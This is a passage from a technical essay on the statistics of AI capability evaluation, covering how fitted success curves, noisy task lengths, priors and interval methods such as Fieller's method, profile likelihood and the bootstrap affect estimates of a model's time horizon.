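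Among the reasonable methods, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 varied by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80% horizon by a factor of 2. Most alternatives lowered recent models' 50% horizons, by up to 35%, and many raised the 80% horizons, by up to 100%. The standard fit's estimate of the 50% horizon, the figure people quote most, is therefore near the high end. Nearly all the results stayed inside METR's published intervals, but intervals that wide would contain most alternatives. Barry still thinks the choice of tasks adds more uncertainty than the choice of curve.

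To compare the methods, Barry removed one family of tasks at a time, refitted each curve to a model's other results and scored its predictions for the missing family. Barry left out whole families because tasks in the same family are so alike that results on some would reveal results on the others. The shared-slope logistic curve scored best on both squared error and likelihood. A penalty pulling slopes towards zero had been a mistake, but when Barry tried pulling each model's slope towards the average, predictions kept improving as the pull got stronger.

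Barry's figures imply a slope of about 0.41 for Opus 4.6 when it has its own, and 0.58 when it shares one with the other models. Sharing the slope lowers its 50% horizon from 12 hours to roughly 8.4. A shared slope is especially appealing near the edge of a test, where there is too little data to estimate the strongest model's own slope. Weaker models mostly fail many of the suite's tasks, so the whole of their curves is visible and the slope can be estimated from them. Sharing the slope also removes the perverse effect of easy tasks. With the slope fixed at 0.58, the example test gives a horizon of 10 hours, and solving the other three 15-minute tasks raises it to 14.

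Using a shared slope adds the assumption that the strongest model's success rate falls with task length as fast as every other model's. If newer models' success rates fall more gradually, a shared slope underestimates their horizons, and the suite has the fewest tasks at the lengths where the difference would show. When a model is near the limit of what the suite can measure, evaluators should probably report fits with and without a shared slope.

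### Letting difficulty bend

All the parametric fits above treat difficulty as a straight line in the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian dropped that restriction, taking the shared-slope logistic as their baseline. In their first model, the log odds of success are

αⱼ − β f(x)

where αⱼ is the ability of model j, β is a slope common to all models, and f is a monotone spline, a smooth curve made of joined polynomial pieces that never decreases. Every AI model has the same f. METR's earlier attempt had given each one a spline of its own and hadn't beaten the baseline, and Nguyen and Fithian think the separate splines were the likely reason. One model's results are a thin basis for a flexible curve, while 26 models' results together can show where difficulty bends.

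Their second model is an explanatory IRT model, meaning one that uses known features of a task to explain its difficulty. It gives each task a difficulty of its own:

difficulty = f(x) + family effect + task effect

The two effects are random deviations, so a 1-hour task or a whole family of tasks can be harder than its length suggests. Another parameter allows for repeated runs of a task having the same outcome. The model calculates the success rate at a given length by averaging over the difficulties a new task of that length might have.

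This averaging affects the 80% horizon in particular. If tasks of one length vary a lot in difficulty, the average success rate declines more gradually than the success rate on a typical task. According to Zhao, Moss (2026) found that switching between these two rates moved the 80% horizon by about an order of magnitude. An evaluator who quotes an 80% horizon therefore needs to say whether it describes an average over tasks or a task of typical difficulty.

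Nguyen and Fithian tested the models by dividing the 79 task families into five groups and predicting each group from the other four. They used four scores: log-likelihood, squared error, and two that directly evaluate the 50% and 80% horizons. They calculated each score in three versions that weight large families differently. Both new models had better average scores than the baseline on all 12 measures. The baseline scored better than METR's standard fit on 11 of the 12, which agrees with Barry's result.

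The gains come from the middle of the scale, where a straight line cuts through the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes. The AI models that benefited most were GPT-4-era models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of their new estimates fall outside METR's original 95% intervals. For most individual AI models, the improvement is too small to distinguish from chance. For the strongest AI models, the baseline and both new statistical models give nearly the same success curve.

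That agreement is reassuring about the tasks in the suite but offers little reassurance about longer ones. The splines are "natural", meaning they continue as straight lines past their last boundary point, so beyond the longest task the flexible model makes the same sort of assumption as the simple one. Nguyen and Fithian give a hypothetical example of what could go wrong, in which the curve bends again past one day of human time. Their plot of difficulty against human time would reveal the bend if someone built tasks of that length, but checks that use only the straight-line model would miss it.

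### Errors in the task lengths

The fits so far treat each task's length as exact. Barry estimated the error in these lengths from tasks with several successful human attempts, and from tasks that METR had estimated first and timed later. About 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of the true length, and about 80% of estimates fall within a factor of four.

Random errors in task-length labels don't cancel out at the top of the scale, because overestimated tasks are overrepresented among those with the longest labels. Suppose that true lengths are centred on 1 hour, with a standard deviation of two doublings, and that the labels have the error Barry found for estimates, about 1.5 doublings. The typical task labelled "16 hours" would then take just under 6 hours, but a model that solved half of these tasks would still get credit for 16-hour work. If the standard deviation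 of true lengths were three doublings, the typical task with that label would take about 9 hours.

Errors in task length also flatten the curve. Every band includes some tasks that belong in a shorter or longer one, so success rates differ less between bands than they should. For a model whose horizon is near the end of the suite, the flatter slope raises the 50% horizon further and lowers the 80% horizon.

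*Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* reports that METR's data listed the easy version of the contributor's task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10. Errors like this may matter more as suites add longer tasks, which are harder to time.

Barry tried to remove the inflation with a method called SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate". Nobody can take the noise out of the labels, but an analyst can add more and see what it does. Barry gave the labels random errors of various sizes, made 200 noisy data sets for each size and refitted the curve to each. The model for the resulting horizons was

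horizon with added noise / observed horizon = exp(cλ)

Here λ is the added noise as a multiple of the noise already present (it is unrelated to the lapse rate), and c is a fitted constant. Setting λ to −1 gives an estimate for labels with no noise. For Opus 4.6, the results were:

| Curve | Before correction | After correction | After correction, private tasks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 12.0 h | 7 h 38 min | 5 h 20 min |
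| Logistic with reliability ceiling | 11.2 h | 7 h 4 min | 5 h 9 min |
| Weibull | 11.2 h | 6 h 49 min | 5 h 13 min |
| Shared-slope logistic | 8.4 h | 7 h 51 min | 5 h 36 min |

(The last three figures in the first column follow from Barry's corrected values and rounded percentage changes.)

The four curves give estimates that differ by up to a factor of 1.4 before the correction and by less than 1.2 after it. The shared-slope estimate changes by only 6%, presumably because noise raises the other estimates largely by flattening Opus 4.6's own slope, and a shared slope prevents that. The correction also makes little difference to the 50% horizons of models before Opus 4.5, which fits this explanation because their horizons lie well inside the suite's range.

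The corrected values deserve less trust than their agreement suggests. SIMEX extrapolates from data with extra noise to data with none, and it depends on Barry's estimate of the noise. In the simulations, adding about as much noise as the labels already contain sometimes left the 50% horizon unchanged and sometimes raised it by 150%. Barry couldn't rule out a true reduction anywhere from 0 to 60%. SIMEX failed with local regression because some of the noisy fits never fell to 50%.

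Other errors in human times push labels in the same direction across the whole scale, not just at the top. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that leaving out failed human attempts makes tasks look shorter than they are, since the people who fail would often have needed longer. But METR thinks its human times probably overstate how long an expert needs, because the people it hires know less about each task's background than professionals doing equivalent work in their own jobs.

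The November 2026 reanalysis by ErnestScribbler carried several of these uncertainties through to the horizons. It treated each human time as uncertain, depending on the number of attempts and whether any had succeeded. That widened the models' confidence intervals by 14%, which is small compared with the shifts from systematic errors and failed attempts described earlier. The rate of progress was much steadier, with the horizons' doubling time changing by less than 10% in every variation. An error that multiplies all the horizons by the same factor shifts the trend line without changing its slope. The slope could change if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, because the long tasks would then have times that are too short relative to the rest. The public data doesn't allow a test of that.

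A forecaster who needs only the doubling time can tolerate errors that would be serious for someone comparing one model's horizon with a fixed threshold in hours.

### Cross-validation and the region without tasks

Cross-validation scores a curve on how well it predicts results that the analyst has set aside. In both studies those results came from the same suite, so the scores mostly reflect the many short and medium tasks. They are good evidence that a shared slope describes METR's data better than separate slopes, and that the relationship between difficulty and task length bends between 2 and 30 minutes. A curve could score best in both comparisons and still be wrong about 64-hour tasks.

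A more demanding test is to set aside the hardest tasks instead of a random selection. The analyst fits the curve to tasks up to some length and checks its predictions on longer ones, which imitates the extrapolation that the estimate requires. On the example test, a logistic curve fitted without the five 16-hour tasks gives a 44% chance of success on each, or 2.2 expected successes. The model succeeded on three. This is weak evidence for the curve, because anything from one to four successes would have been consistent with the prediction.

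This check is stronger when run on weaker models. For a model with a half-hour horizon, an evaluator can fit the curve to tasks of up to half an hour and compare its predictions with results on tasks of 1 to 8 hours. A suite like METR's has many more tasks in that range. If a formula repeatedly fails there, the evaluator has good reason not to extend it for the strongest model. If it succeeds, it has worked over several doublings for other models on existing tasks. Extending it beyond the suite still assumes that the strongest model and tasks not yet built will behave the same way.

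Other ways of dealing with the choice of curve don't remove this requirement. Averaging over several curves, as toxicologists do, makes the answer depend less on any one formula, and a prior on ability can keep an estimate from reaching implausible values, but neither supplies results at the missing lengths. Every cross-validation score in Barry's study and in Nguyen and Fithian's would have been the same whether Opus 4.6's true success rate on 64-hour tasks was 30% or zero.

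## Estimating ability when a model solves everything

When a model solves every task in a test, raising its estimated ability always makes the results more probable, so maximum likelihood gives an infinite estimate. Several other methods give finite estimates. These are close to each other and to the maximum likelihood estimate when the model has a middling score, but they differ widely when it has a perfect score, because the results then only show that its ability is above some level.

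### Why maximum likelihood gives infinity

Take 20 items that follow the Rasch model, all of difficulty 0, and a model that solves them all. Its chance of success on each item is p = 1 / (1 + exp(−θ)), so the log-likelihood is

ln L(θ) = 20 ln p = −20 ln(1 + exp(−θ))

The derivative is 20(1 − p), which is positive at every finite θ, so the log-likelihood keeps rising towards zero without reaching a maximum. But it soon becomes almost flat. A model with an ability of 5 would solve all 20 items 87% of the time, and one with an ability of 10 would do so 99.9% of the time, so a perfect score is only weak evidence for 10 over 5.

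The same thing happens when the items differ in difficulty. *Hot on the trail of Warm* (2020), from the test-analysis software package dexter, explains that in the Rasch model the maximum-likelihood ability is the one at which the expected number of solved items equals the observed number. No finite ability has an expected score of 20 out of 20.

A fitted success curve has a slope as well as an ability, and it can break down even if the model fails some tasks. Albert and Anderson worked out the exact condition in 1984, and Kosmidis and Firth (2018), in *Jeffreys-prior penalty, finiteness and shrinkage in binomial-response generalized linear models*, restate it. A logistic regression has an infinite coefficient if and only if the data are separated. With task length as the only predictor, this means that a single cutoff divides the solved tasks from the failed ones, possibly with mixed results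 at the cutoff itself. A perfect score also counts as separated. On the example test, separation could take three forms:

| Results | Slope b | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Solves everything up to 4 hours, fails all five 16-hour tasks | Infinite | Anywhere from 4 to 16 hours |
| Solves everything up to 4 hours and one to four of the 16-hour tasks | Infinite | Exactly 16 hours |
| Solves all 125 tasks | Undetermined | Anywhere above 16 hours |

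In the middle row, the horizon is the same whether the model solves one or four of the five longest tasks. In the last row, a curve that drops vertically just after 16 hours fits as well as one that never drops. A perfect score implies an infinite ability only if the analyst fixes the slope, as in the Rasch model.

Software may not warn the user about this. Kosmidis and Firth estimated the strengths of basketball teams from the first 262 games of a season, in which the Philadelphia 76ers had lost all 17 of theirs. A standard program estimated the team's strength relative to the San Antonio Spurs as −19.24, with a standard error of 844.97, when the correct value was minus infinity. Taken literally, the output gave no evidence that the 76ers were weaker than the Spurs, who had won 13 of 17. A very large estimate with a far larger standard error is a typical sign of separation, and the brglm2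 package for R can test for it directly.

Some analysts drop the affected estimate. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026) compared the precision of ability estimates for 22 models in 57 subjects and excluded one of the 1,254 estimates because of separation. Dropping one estimate makes little difference to an average, but in an evaluation of the strongest available model, it could be the one people most need.

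### Three estimators that stay finite

Thomas Warm proposed an alternative in 1989 to correct a bias, since maximum likelihood tends to make high abilities too high and low ones too low. Warm's estimate maximizes

ln L(θ) + ½ ln I(θ)

where I(θ) is the test information, here 20p(1 − p). As θ increases, ln L can't rise above zero, while the information falls towards zero and its logarithm towards minus infinity. The sum must therefore peak at a finite ability. If the model solves s of n equally difficult Rasch items, the peak is at

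θ = ln((s + ½) / (n − s + ½))

This amounts to adding half a success and half a failure to the results. For 20 out of 20, it gives ln(20.5 / 0.5) = 3.71. *On the Finiteness of the Weighted Likelihood Estimator of Ability* (Magis and Verhelst, 2016) proves that Warm's estimate is finite for all the usual IRT models, whatever the items and results.

Firth developed the same idea independently in 1993 for models with several parameters. For a logistic regression with coefficients β, Firth's method maximizes

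ln L(β) + ½ ln |XᵀWX|

Each row of X contains a 1 and one task's length, and W is a diagonal matrix of the values p(1 − p). The determinant measures how much information the test gives about all the coefficients together. Kosmidis and Firth proved that it falls to zero whenever a coefficient goes to infinity, so the maximum is always at finite values unless one predictor duplicates others. With 20 equal Rasch items, there is only one coefficient, and Firth's estimate equals Warm's.

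A Bayesian analyst instead starts from a prior, a distribution that describes which abilities are plausible before the test. With a normal prior of mean μ and standard deviation σ, the most probable ability after the test (the posterior mode) maximizes

ln L(θ) − (θ − μ)² / (2σ²)

The last term falls without limit as θ moves away from μ, which keeps the estimate finite. For the 20 solved items and a prior mean of 0, the maximum is where

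20(1 − p) = θ / σ²

This gives 2.13 for a standard deviation of 1 and 3.18 for a standard deviation of 2. Some analysts report the posterior mean instead, which would be about 2.2 and 3.5, respectively.

A cruder approach lowers the perfect score slightly. *The Efficacy of Warm's Weighted Mean Likelihood Estimate (WLE) Correction* (Linacre, 2009) counts 25 out of 25 as 24.7. The table applies that rule and the other methods to the 20-item case. Its last column gives the number of failures that would produce the same ability estimate under maximum likelihood.

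| Method | Ability | Implied success rate | Equivalent failures out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | Infinite | 100% | 0 |
| Normal prior, SD 1,000 | 14.2 | 99.9999% | 0.00001 |
| Normal prior, SD 5 | 4.7 | 99.1% | 0.2 |
| Score lowered by 0.3 | 4.2 | 98.5% | 0.3 |
| Warm or Firth | 3.7 | 97.6% | 0.5 |
| Normal prior, SD 2 | 3.2 | 96.0% | 0.8 |
| Normal prior, SD 1 | 2.1 | 89.4% | 2.1 |

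A prior with a standard deviation of 1, which is a common choice, has the same effect as marking two of the solved items as failures. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) used this prior to place 192 models on tests of how safely they behave. The prior with a standard deviation of 1,000 is equivalent to the weak penalty in Takayama and Shimizu's main analysis. A prior that weak guarantees a finite estimate, but there is no reason to believe it.

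### What a perfect score establishes

A model with a true success rate of 86% would solve all 20 items 5% of the time. The perfect score is therefore good evidence that the success rate is above 86%, which corresponds to an ability of about 1.8. Every estimate in the table is above 1.8, and the results set no upper limit that would rule any of them out.

When the model fails a fair number of items, the choice of method matters much less. If it had solved 15 of the 20, maximum likelihood would give 1.10, Warm's method 1.04, and the priors with standard deviations of 2 and 1 would give 1.03 and 0.88. Linacre likewise found that, on a 25-item test, the bias that Warm's method corrects was at most 0.23, less than half a standard error, across the abilities the test could usefully measure.

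The differences look larger on a time scale. Suppose the 20 items are 1-hour tasks, and the analyst treats the example test's slope of 0.457 as known. Dividing each ability by the slope gives the number of doublings beyond 1 hour. The 50% time horizon is then 25 hours with the narrower prior, 125 hours with the wider one and about 280 hours with Warm's method. The lower limit on the horizon, 16 hours, also depends on the assumed slope. Without that assumption, the results show only that the model solves at least 86% of 1-hour tasks.

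Warm's estimate for a perfect score also depends on the length of the test. For n items of the same difficulty, it equals ln(2n + 1), so it rises from 3.7 for 20 items to 6.0 for 200. The extra successes show that the success rate is closer to 100%, but they imply a much higher ability only if the logistic curve is accurate at success rates above 99%, where a few broken tasks could change the result.

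Firth's method can also estimate the slope, but the result may be absurd. If a model solved all 125 tasks in the example test, the longest of which takes 16 hours, the method would give a slope of 0.36 and a 50% time horizon of about 11,500 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. A curve with a 64-hour horizon would fit nearly as well, with a penalized likelihood lower by a factor of only about 1.5.

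A finite estimate also comes with a finite standard error, which can be falsely reassuring. Kosmidis and Firth point out that the usual intervals around such estimates must fail if the true value is extreme enough. In the 20-item case, Warm's estimate has a standard error of about 1.5, so the usual 95% interval runs from 0.8 to 6.6. No other score gives a higher upper limit, so if a model's true ability is 7, the interval will miss it every time.

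### Shrinkage towards earlier models

A prior moves an estimate towards the prior's own centre, an effect known as shrinkage. If the test result and the prior are both roughly normal, the combined estimate is a weighted average:

estimate = w × test result + (1 − w) × prior mean, with w = σ² / (σ² + SE²)

Suppose earlier models had time horizons centred on 2 hours, with a standard deviation of two doublings. The example test puts the new model at 17 hours with a standard error of 1.3 doublings, so the weight on the test result, w, is 0.70 and the combined estimate is about 9 hours. For a result in the middle of the test, with a standard error of 0.55 doublings, w would be 0.93. Shrinkage is therefore greatest for the most capable models, which the test measures least precisely.

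Shrinkage makes sense if the new model is a typical member of the group that the prior describes. An evaluator who tests 50 similar versions of a model and picks the one with the highest score has probably picked one whose score was partly luck, so moving its estimate towards the average will usually bring it closer to the truth. But a new frontier model isn't a random draw from the same group as its predecessors, because its developer has usually trained it with more computing power or better methods, and people test it because they expect it to be stronger. If the prior is centred on earlier models, shrinkage removes part of that improvement from the estimate as if it were luck.

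For example, *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) estimates the abilities of 24 models on the ProofGrid benchmark, using a normal prior with a standard deviation of 1. On a task of reconstructing hidden parts of proofs, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview has an estimated ability of 2.14, while the hardest problems have difficulties of around 1.6. The model's estimate is therefore extrapolated, and it depends partly on a prior centred on the average of a group that includes much older models such as GPT-4o. This is harmless when the estimate is used to describe a benchmark.

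Shrinking the ability estimate would be risky in a safety judgement because it could understate what the model can do. If the threshold for extra precautions were an ability of 3, a model that solved all 20 items would be estimated below it with a prior standard deviation of 1 and above it with a standard deviation of 2, even though its behaviour was identical. Shrinking other parameters can have a different effect. For example, METR's penalty on slopes raised strong models' time horizons.

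Warm had a related objection to priors. If two groups with different ability distributions take the same test, a Bayesian who knows the distributions has to use a different prior for each group, so identical answers can lead to different estimates. Similarly, a model from a developer with a weak record would get a lower ability estimate than a competitor's model with the same results. Warm's own weighting depends only on the test, but it is mathematically still a prior, known as the Jeffreys prior, so using it still requires an assumption.

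### When a prior helps, and what to state

Priors make comparisons between models more stable. Under maximum likelihood, the estimated ability is 2.9 for a model that solves 19 of the 20 items and infinite for one that solves all 20. A single faulty item could account for the difference. With a prior standard deviation of 1, the estimates are 1.8 and 2.1, a more sensible gap for one item.

Priors also help in estimating item parameters, especially when there are many items and few models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models in half and fitted each half separately. Without priors on the item parameters, the 25 items that seemed to distinguish best between models in one half kept only 28% of their estimated discrimination in the other half on one benchmark, and 38% on another. With priors, they kept 68% and 76%. This is strong evidence for regularizing item parameters when there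 are only a couple of hundred models, but it doesn't show that a prior gives the right ability for a model stronger than all of them.

*Bayes Modal Estimation in Item Response Models* (Mislevy, 1985) describes two-stage priors, in which the distribution of ability in the population has its own parameters. An evaluator could extend this by letting the prior mean rise with a model's release date, instead of fixing it at the average of past models. If the trend predicted a horizon of 8 hours for the new model instead of 2, with the same standard deviation of two doublings, the combined estimate in the earlier example would be about 13.5 hours instead of 9. This prior seems much more reasonable for a frontier model, but the estimate would still understate a sudden jump in ability. The evaluator also shouldn't add the result to the trend data as an independent measurement, because that would count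 the trend twice.

An evaluator who uses a prior should state its mean and standard deviation, which models it came from, and whether the estimate is a posterior mode or mean. They should also report the raw results (here, 20 out of 20 at difficulty 0) and repeat the estimate with a prior twice as wide. Doubling the standard deviation from 1 to 2 raises the estimated ability from 2.1 to 3.2 for a model that solved all 20 items, but only from 0.88 to 1.03 for one that solved 15. If the change is large enough to affect a decision, the evaluator shouldn't use the lower estimate as evidence that the model is below a safety threshold.

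## Computing an interval when the hard end has few tasks

An interval around a capability estimate should widen as a test runs out of hard tasks, mostly on the upper side. Some standard methods fail to widen it this way. On the example test, where the estimated 50% time horizon is 17 hours, the upper limit is 97 hours with one textbook method and 1,400 hours with another, even though both use the same results, logistic curve and 95% confidence level.

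### Dividing by an uncertain slope

The log odds of success are a − bx, where a is the intercept of the success curve and b is its slope. The 50% horizon, on the same scale as x, is therefore h = a / b. In the example, a is 1.857 with a standard error of 0.28, and b is 0.457 with a standard error of 0.147. With the intercept fixed, the horizon is 8 hours if the slope is one standard error higher, 63 hours if it is one lower, and about 2,650 hours if it is two lower. The horizon goes to infinity as the slope approaches zero.

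The delta method replaces this ratio with a straight-line approximation. Small errors δa and δb change h by about (δa − hδb) / b, which gives

Var(h) ≈ (V_a − 2hC + h²V_b) / b²

The intercept has variance V_a = 0.0803, the slope has variance V_b = 0.0216, and their covariance is C = 0.0104. The standard error of h is therefore 1.30 doublings, and the 95% interval is 4.06 ± 2.54 doublings, or 2.9 to 97 hours. The interval is symmetric in doublings, although a slope error of a given size moves the horizon much further up than down.

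Fieller's method avoids the division. If the true horizon is h₀, then a − h₀b should be zero apart from random error. The interval contains every h₀ for which that quantity lies within 1.96 standard errors of zero:

(a − h₀b)² ≤ 3.84 (V_a − 2h₀C + h₀²V_b)

Setting the two sides equal gives a quadratic equation in h₀. In the example, its solutions are 2.38 and 10.45, so the interval runs from 5.2 to about 1,400 hours.

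The interval has an upper limit only if b² is greater than 3.84V_b, which means the slope differs from zero at the 5% level. Otherwise, the results are compatible with a success rate that never falls. For a model that solves most of its tasks, Fieller's method then includes every horizon above some lower limit, along with some implausibly short horizons from curves that rise with task length. An evaluator who assumes that longer tasks are no easier can discard the short horizons and conclude only that the horizon is at least the lower limit.

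The table also shows what happens if the model solves all five 16-hour tasks instead of three, with every other result unchanged. The third method, profile likelihood, is explained below.

| | 3 of 5 longest tasks solved | 5 of 5 solved |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate | 17 hours | 90 hours |
| Delta method | 2.9 to 97 hours | 1.1 to 7,000 hours |
| Fieller's method | 5.2 to 1,400 hours | 8.8 to about 10⁴⁸ hours |
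| Profile likelihood | 5.3 to 1,400 hours | 9.4 hours to no usable limit |

The model in the last column did strictly better, yet the delta method's lower limit fell from 2.9 hours to 1.1. This happened because the flatter slope increased the standard error and the method widened the interval equally in both directions. Fieller's lower limit rose, as it should. Its upper limit exists because the slope is 2.04 standard errors from zero, just over the required 1.96, but a report should not include it.

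Fieller's upper limit is also very sensitive to the confidence level. In the original example, it is 320 hours at 90% confidence, 1,400 at 95% and 3.3 million at 99%, and there is no upper limit at 99.9%. The lower limit only falls from 6.0 hours at 90% to 4.1 at 99%.

Most of this uncertainty comes from the slope. If the evaluator knew that the slope was exactly 0.457, the 95% interval would be 7.4 to 38 hours, which is why sharing a slope with other models can narrow an interval so much. The 80% horizon is an interpolation, and Fieller's method gives it a much narrower interval of 0.9 to 8 hours, even with the slope unknown.

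### Why finite error bars can't carry a guarantee

An interval method's coverage is the probability that its interval contains the true value. A 95% method should achieve at least 95% whatever the true value is. Gleser and Hwang (1987), in *The Nonexistence of 100(1-α)% Confidence Sets of Finite Expected Diameter*, proved that for some problems, no method that guarantees any positive coverage can produce intervals of finite average length. One such problem is inverse regression, which means finding the input at which a fitted line reaches a given value. A time horizon is an input of this kind.

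Dufour (1997), in *Some Impossibility Theorems in Econometrics with Applications to Structural and Dynamic Models*, extended the result to a wider class of models, including ones with discrete data such as successes and failures. Applied to time horizons, the main conditions are:

- The number of tasks is fixed.
- The true horizon could be arbitrarily long.
- The true slope could be arbitrarily close to zero, where very different horizons give almost the same probabilities for every result.
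- Small changes in the curve make only small changes in those probabilities, and no result becomes impossible.

Under such conditions, a method that always gives finite intervals can't guarantee coverage above zero, because for some possible true curve its intervals almost always miss the true value. A valid method must therefore sometimes return an unbounded interval. Dufour adds that corrected standard errors and bootstrapping can't solve the problem if the intervals are still always finite.

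The interval around Warm's estimate for a perfect score had this weakness, as does any method that always gives a finite upper limit. Counting how many tasks of each length the model solves, the example test has 61 × 41 × 21 × 6 = 315,126 possible results. With a finite number of results, there must be a largest upper limit, and no interval will include a horizon longer than that.

Adding tasks doesn't remove the difficulty. *Existence and nonexistence theorems of finite diameter sequential confidence regions* (Hwang and Liu, 1992) notes that, in models of this kind, finite intervals can have the right coverage in the limit as the sample grows and still have a minimum coverage of zero at any fixed sample size. An evaluator also can't use Fieller's method only when it gives a finite interval, because Tsao (1998) showed that, under some conditions, the minimum coverage among those finite intervals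 is also zero.

The theorem concerns the worst case, so a particular finite interval may still be a good one. But if a method gives a finite interval whatever the model scores, its 95% coverage depends on assuming that the true horizon isn't too long and the true curve isn't too flat. The evaluator should state that assumption, especially if someone intends to use the upper limit.

### Profile likelihood

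Fieller's method treats errors in the intercept and slope as normally distributed, which is doubtful when a few tasks determine the slope. The profile likelihood method works directly with the probability of the observed results:

1. Choose a candidate horizon h₀.
2. Find the slope that makes the results most probable for that horizon, and record the log-likelihood.
3. Repeat this for a range of horizons.
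4. Keep every horizon whose log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the maximum.

The cutoff is a drop of 1.92 in log-likelihood, half of 3.84, the 95% point of the chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. In the example, the maximum log-likelihood is −44.59. For a horizon of 512 hours, the best slope is 0.21 and the log-likelihood is −46.14, which is 1.55 below the maximum, so 512 hours stays in the interval. That curve predicts success rates of 91%, 87%, 81% and 74% at the four task lengths, compared with 95%, 85%, 70% and 60% observed. The fit is poor, but not poor enough to reject. For 2,048 hours the drop is 2.04, so the interval excludes it.

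As the candidate horizon increases without limit, the best curve flattens toward the overall success rate of 86.4%. The drop for that flat line is 5.1, so the interval has an upper limit. When the model solves all five of the longest tasks, the drop is only 2.04, and the upper limit is again meaningless.

The likelihood method also works when there is no finite estimate to put in the delta or Fieller formulas, as when the model solves all 125 tasks. A horizon of exactly 16 hours would then give the model an even chance on each of the five longest tasks, lowering the log-likelihood by 3.5, while any longer horizon could fit the results perfectly. The interval would be "above 16 hours". This is a very conservative use of the successes on shorter tasks, because the method allows an infinitely steep curve.

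All three calculations treat the results as independent, which is reasonable for a test of unrelated tasks that are each tried once. Nguyen and Fithian point out that this assumption is wrong for METR's data, where it would make the intervals too short. An evaluator can still use Fieller's method there if they estimate the variances and covariance by resampling whole task families.

### METR's bootstrap

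METR computes its intervals with a bootstrap, which means it repeatedly redraws the data and refits the curve. Separately for each model, it draws task families at random with replacement, so some appear twice and others not at all. It then draws tasks within each of those families and attempts within each task, and recomputes the family weights before refitting the curve. Reproducing METR's results in early 2026 took about 300,000 logistic fits, mostly for these intervals.

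The procedure accounts for chance in which tasks METR built. With 79 families, any given family is missing from about 37% of the draws. If each RE-Bench task is its own family, many draws leave out several of the hard tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 solved, and others count some of them twice.

The intervals reflect the small number of tasks at the hard end. The table shows how far each limit lies from the estimate on Time Horizon 1.1. All rows except the last use figures that METR (2026) published with the new suite, before its March correction.

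| Model | 50% horizon | Estimate ÷ lower limit | Upper limit ÷ estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 min | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| o3 | 2.0 h | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 h | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 h | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 h | 2.3 | 5.5 |

For o3 the interval is nearly symmetrical. For Opus 4.6 the upper side extends to 5.5 times the estimate, while the lower side has changed little.

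These intervals describe how much an estimate might change with a new set of tasks. METR notes that they overstate the random variation from rerunning a model on the same suite. They also overstate the uncertainty in a comparison between two models that attempted the same tasks, because a draw with unusually easy tasks raises both horizons. An evaluator comparing two models should therefore use the same drawn tasks for both and calculate the ratio of their horizons in each draw.

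The bootstrap leaves out several kinds of uncertainty. Every draw uses the logistic curve, so the interval doesn't allow for a different shape. Task lengths stay fixed, so a 6-hour task mislabelled "16 hours" keeps that label in every draw. No draw can contain a kind of task that the suite lacks, or a task longer than 30 hours. If a model solved every task in the hardest band, it also solves every task drawn from that band, which makes the slope look more certain than it is.

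An evaluator can account for some of this by refitting each draw with two or three plausible curves, which shows how much the upper limit depends on the choice of curve. The evaluator can also redraw the task lengths from their estimated error distributions, so that the interval includes uncertainty in those lengths. The added noise also tends to raise a strong model's horizon, so the increase in the interval's width is more trustworthy than its new centre.

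### Resamples that never cross 50%

In some bootstrap draws, the fitted curve may be flat or rise with task length, so it never falls to 50%. Code that divides a by b can then produce a badly wrong horizon. If a is 1.9 and b is −0.02, the formula gives h = −95, or a horizon of 2⁻⁹⁵ hours. A draw in which the model showed no sign of failing on longer tasks would then rank lowest and pull down the lower limit.

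Dropping these draws is also a mistake, since they contain the strongest evidence for a long horizon. If a draw's curve stays above 50% at every task length, its horizon should count as longer than any finite value. If 4% of the draws are like this, the 97.5th percentile lies among them, and the 95% interval has no upper limit. Dropping them would produce a finite limit from the remaining 96%.

This rule makes the bootstrap agree with Fieller's method in large samples, including when there is no upper limit. A horizon exceeds a length t if the curve is still above 50% at t, which means that a − tb is positive. A draw that never crosses 50% meets that condition at every t. If the drawn intercepts and slopes are normally distributed around the original fit, Fieller's upper limit is the length at which 2.5% of the draws still meet the condition.

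On the example test, about one simulated data set in a thousand would have a slope of zero or less, by the normal approximation. That share would rise to about one in 50 if the model solved all five 16-hour tasks and the evaluator simulated new results from the fitted curve. Evaluators should publish the share next to the interval. They should separately handle curves that lie below 50% at every task length, because those indicate a horizon below the test's range.

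### How much of a Bayesian limit comes from the prior

A Bayesian interval, usually called a credible interval, combines the likelihood with prior distributions for the horizon and slope. The interval is the middle 95% of the resulting distribution. If the prior on the horizon gives little weight to extreme values, the interval has a sensible upper limit even when the results barely constrain it. That limit may come almost entirely from the prior, which is easiest to check by printing the prior's own interval beside the final one.

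The table shows this calculation for the example test, using three normal priors on the logarithm of the horizon. The prior on the logarithm of the slope is uniform within wide limits, and the calculation treats errors in the fitted intercept and slope as normally distributed.

| Prior centre | Prior standard deviation | Prior's 95% interval | Median after the test | 95% interval after the test |
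|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 2 doublings | 8 minutes to 30 hours | 12 hours | 4.9 to 55 hours |
| 8 hours | 2 doublings | 32 minutes to 121 hours | 17 hours | 5.7 to 105 hours |
| 2 hours | 4 doublings | 31 seconds to 460 hours | 20 hours | 5.7 to 340 hours |

The test determines the lower limit, which is almost the same in all three rows although the priors' lower limits range from half a minute to half an hour. The upper limits differ by a factor of six and stay close to those of the priors. In the last row, the test lowered the upper limit only from 460 hours to 340. In the first row, it raised the limit from 30 hours to 55, because the results didn't fit well with a prior centred on 2 hours.

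The first row's median is higher than the 9 hours that a simple weighted average gives for the same prior. The weighted average treats the test result as symmetrical around 17 hours, but the likelihood falls steeply below about 6 hours and slowly above 17, which puts more weight on longer horizons.

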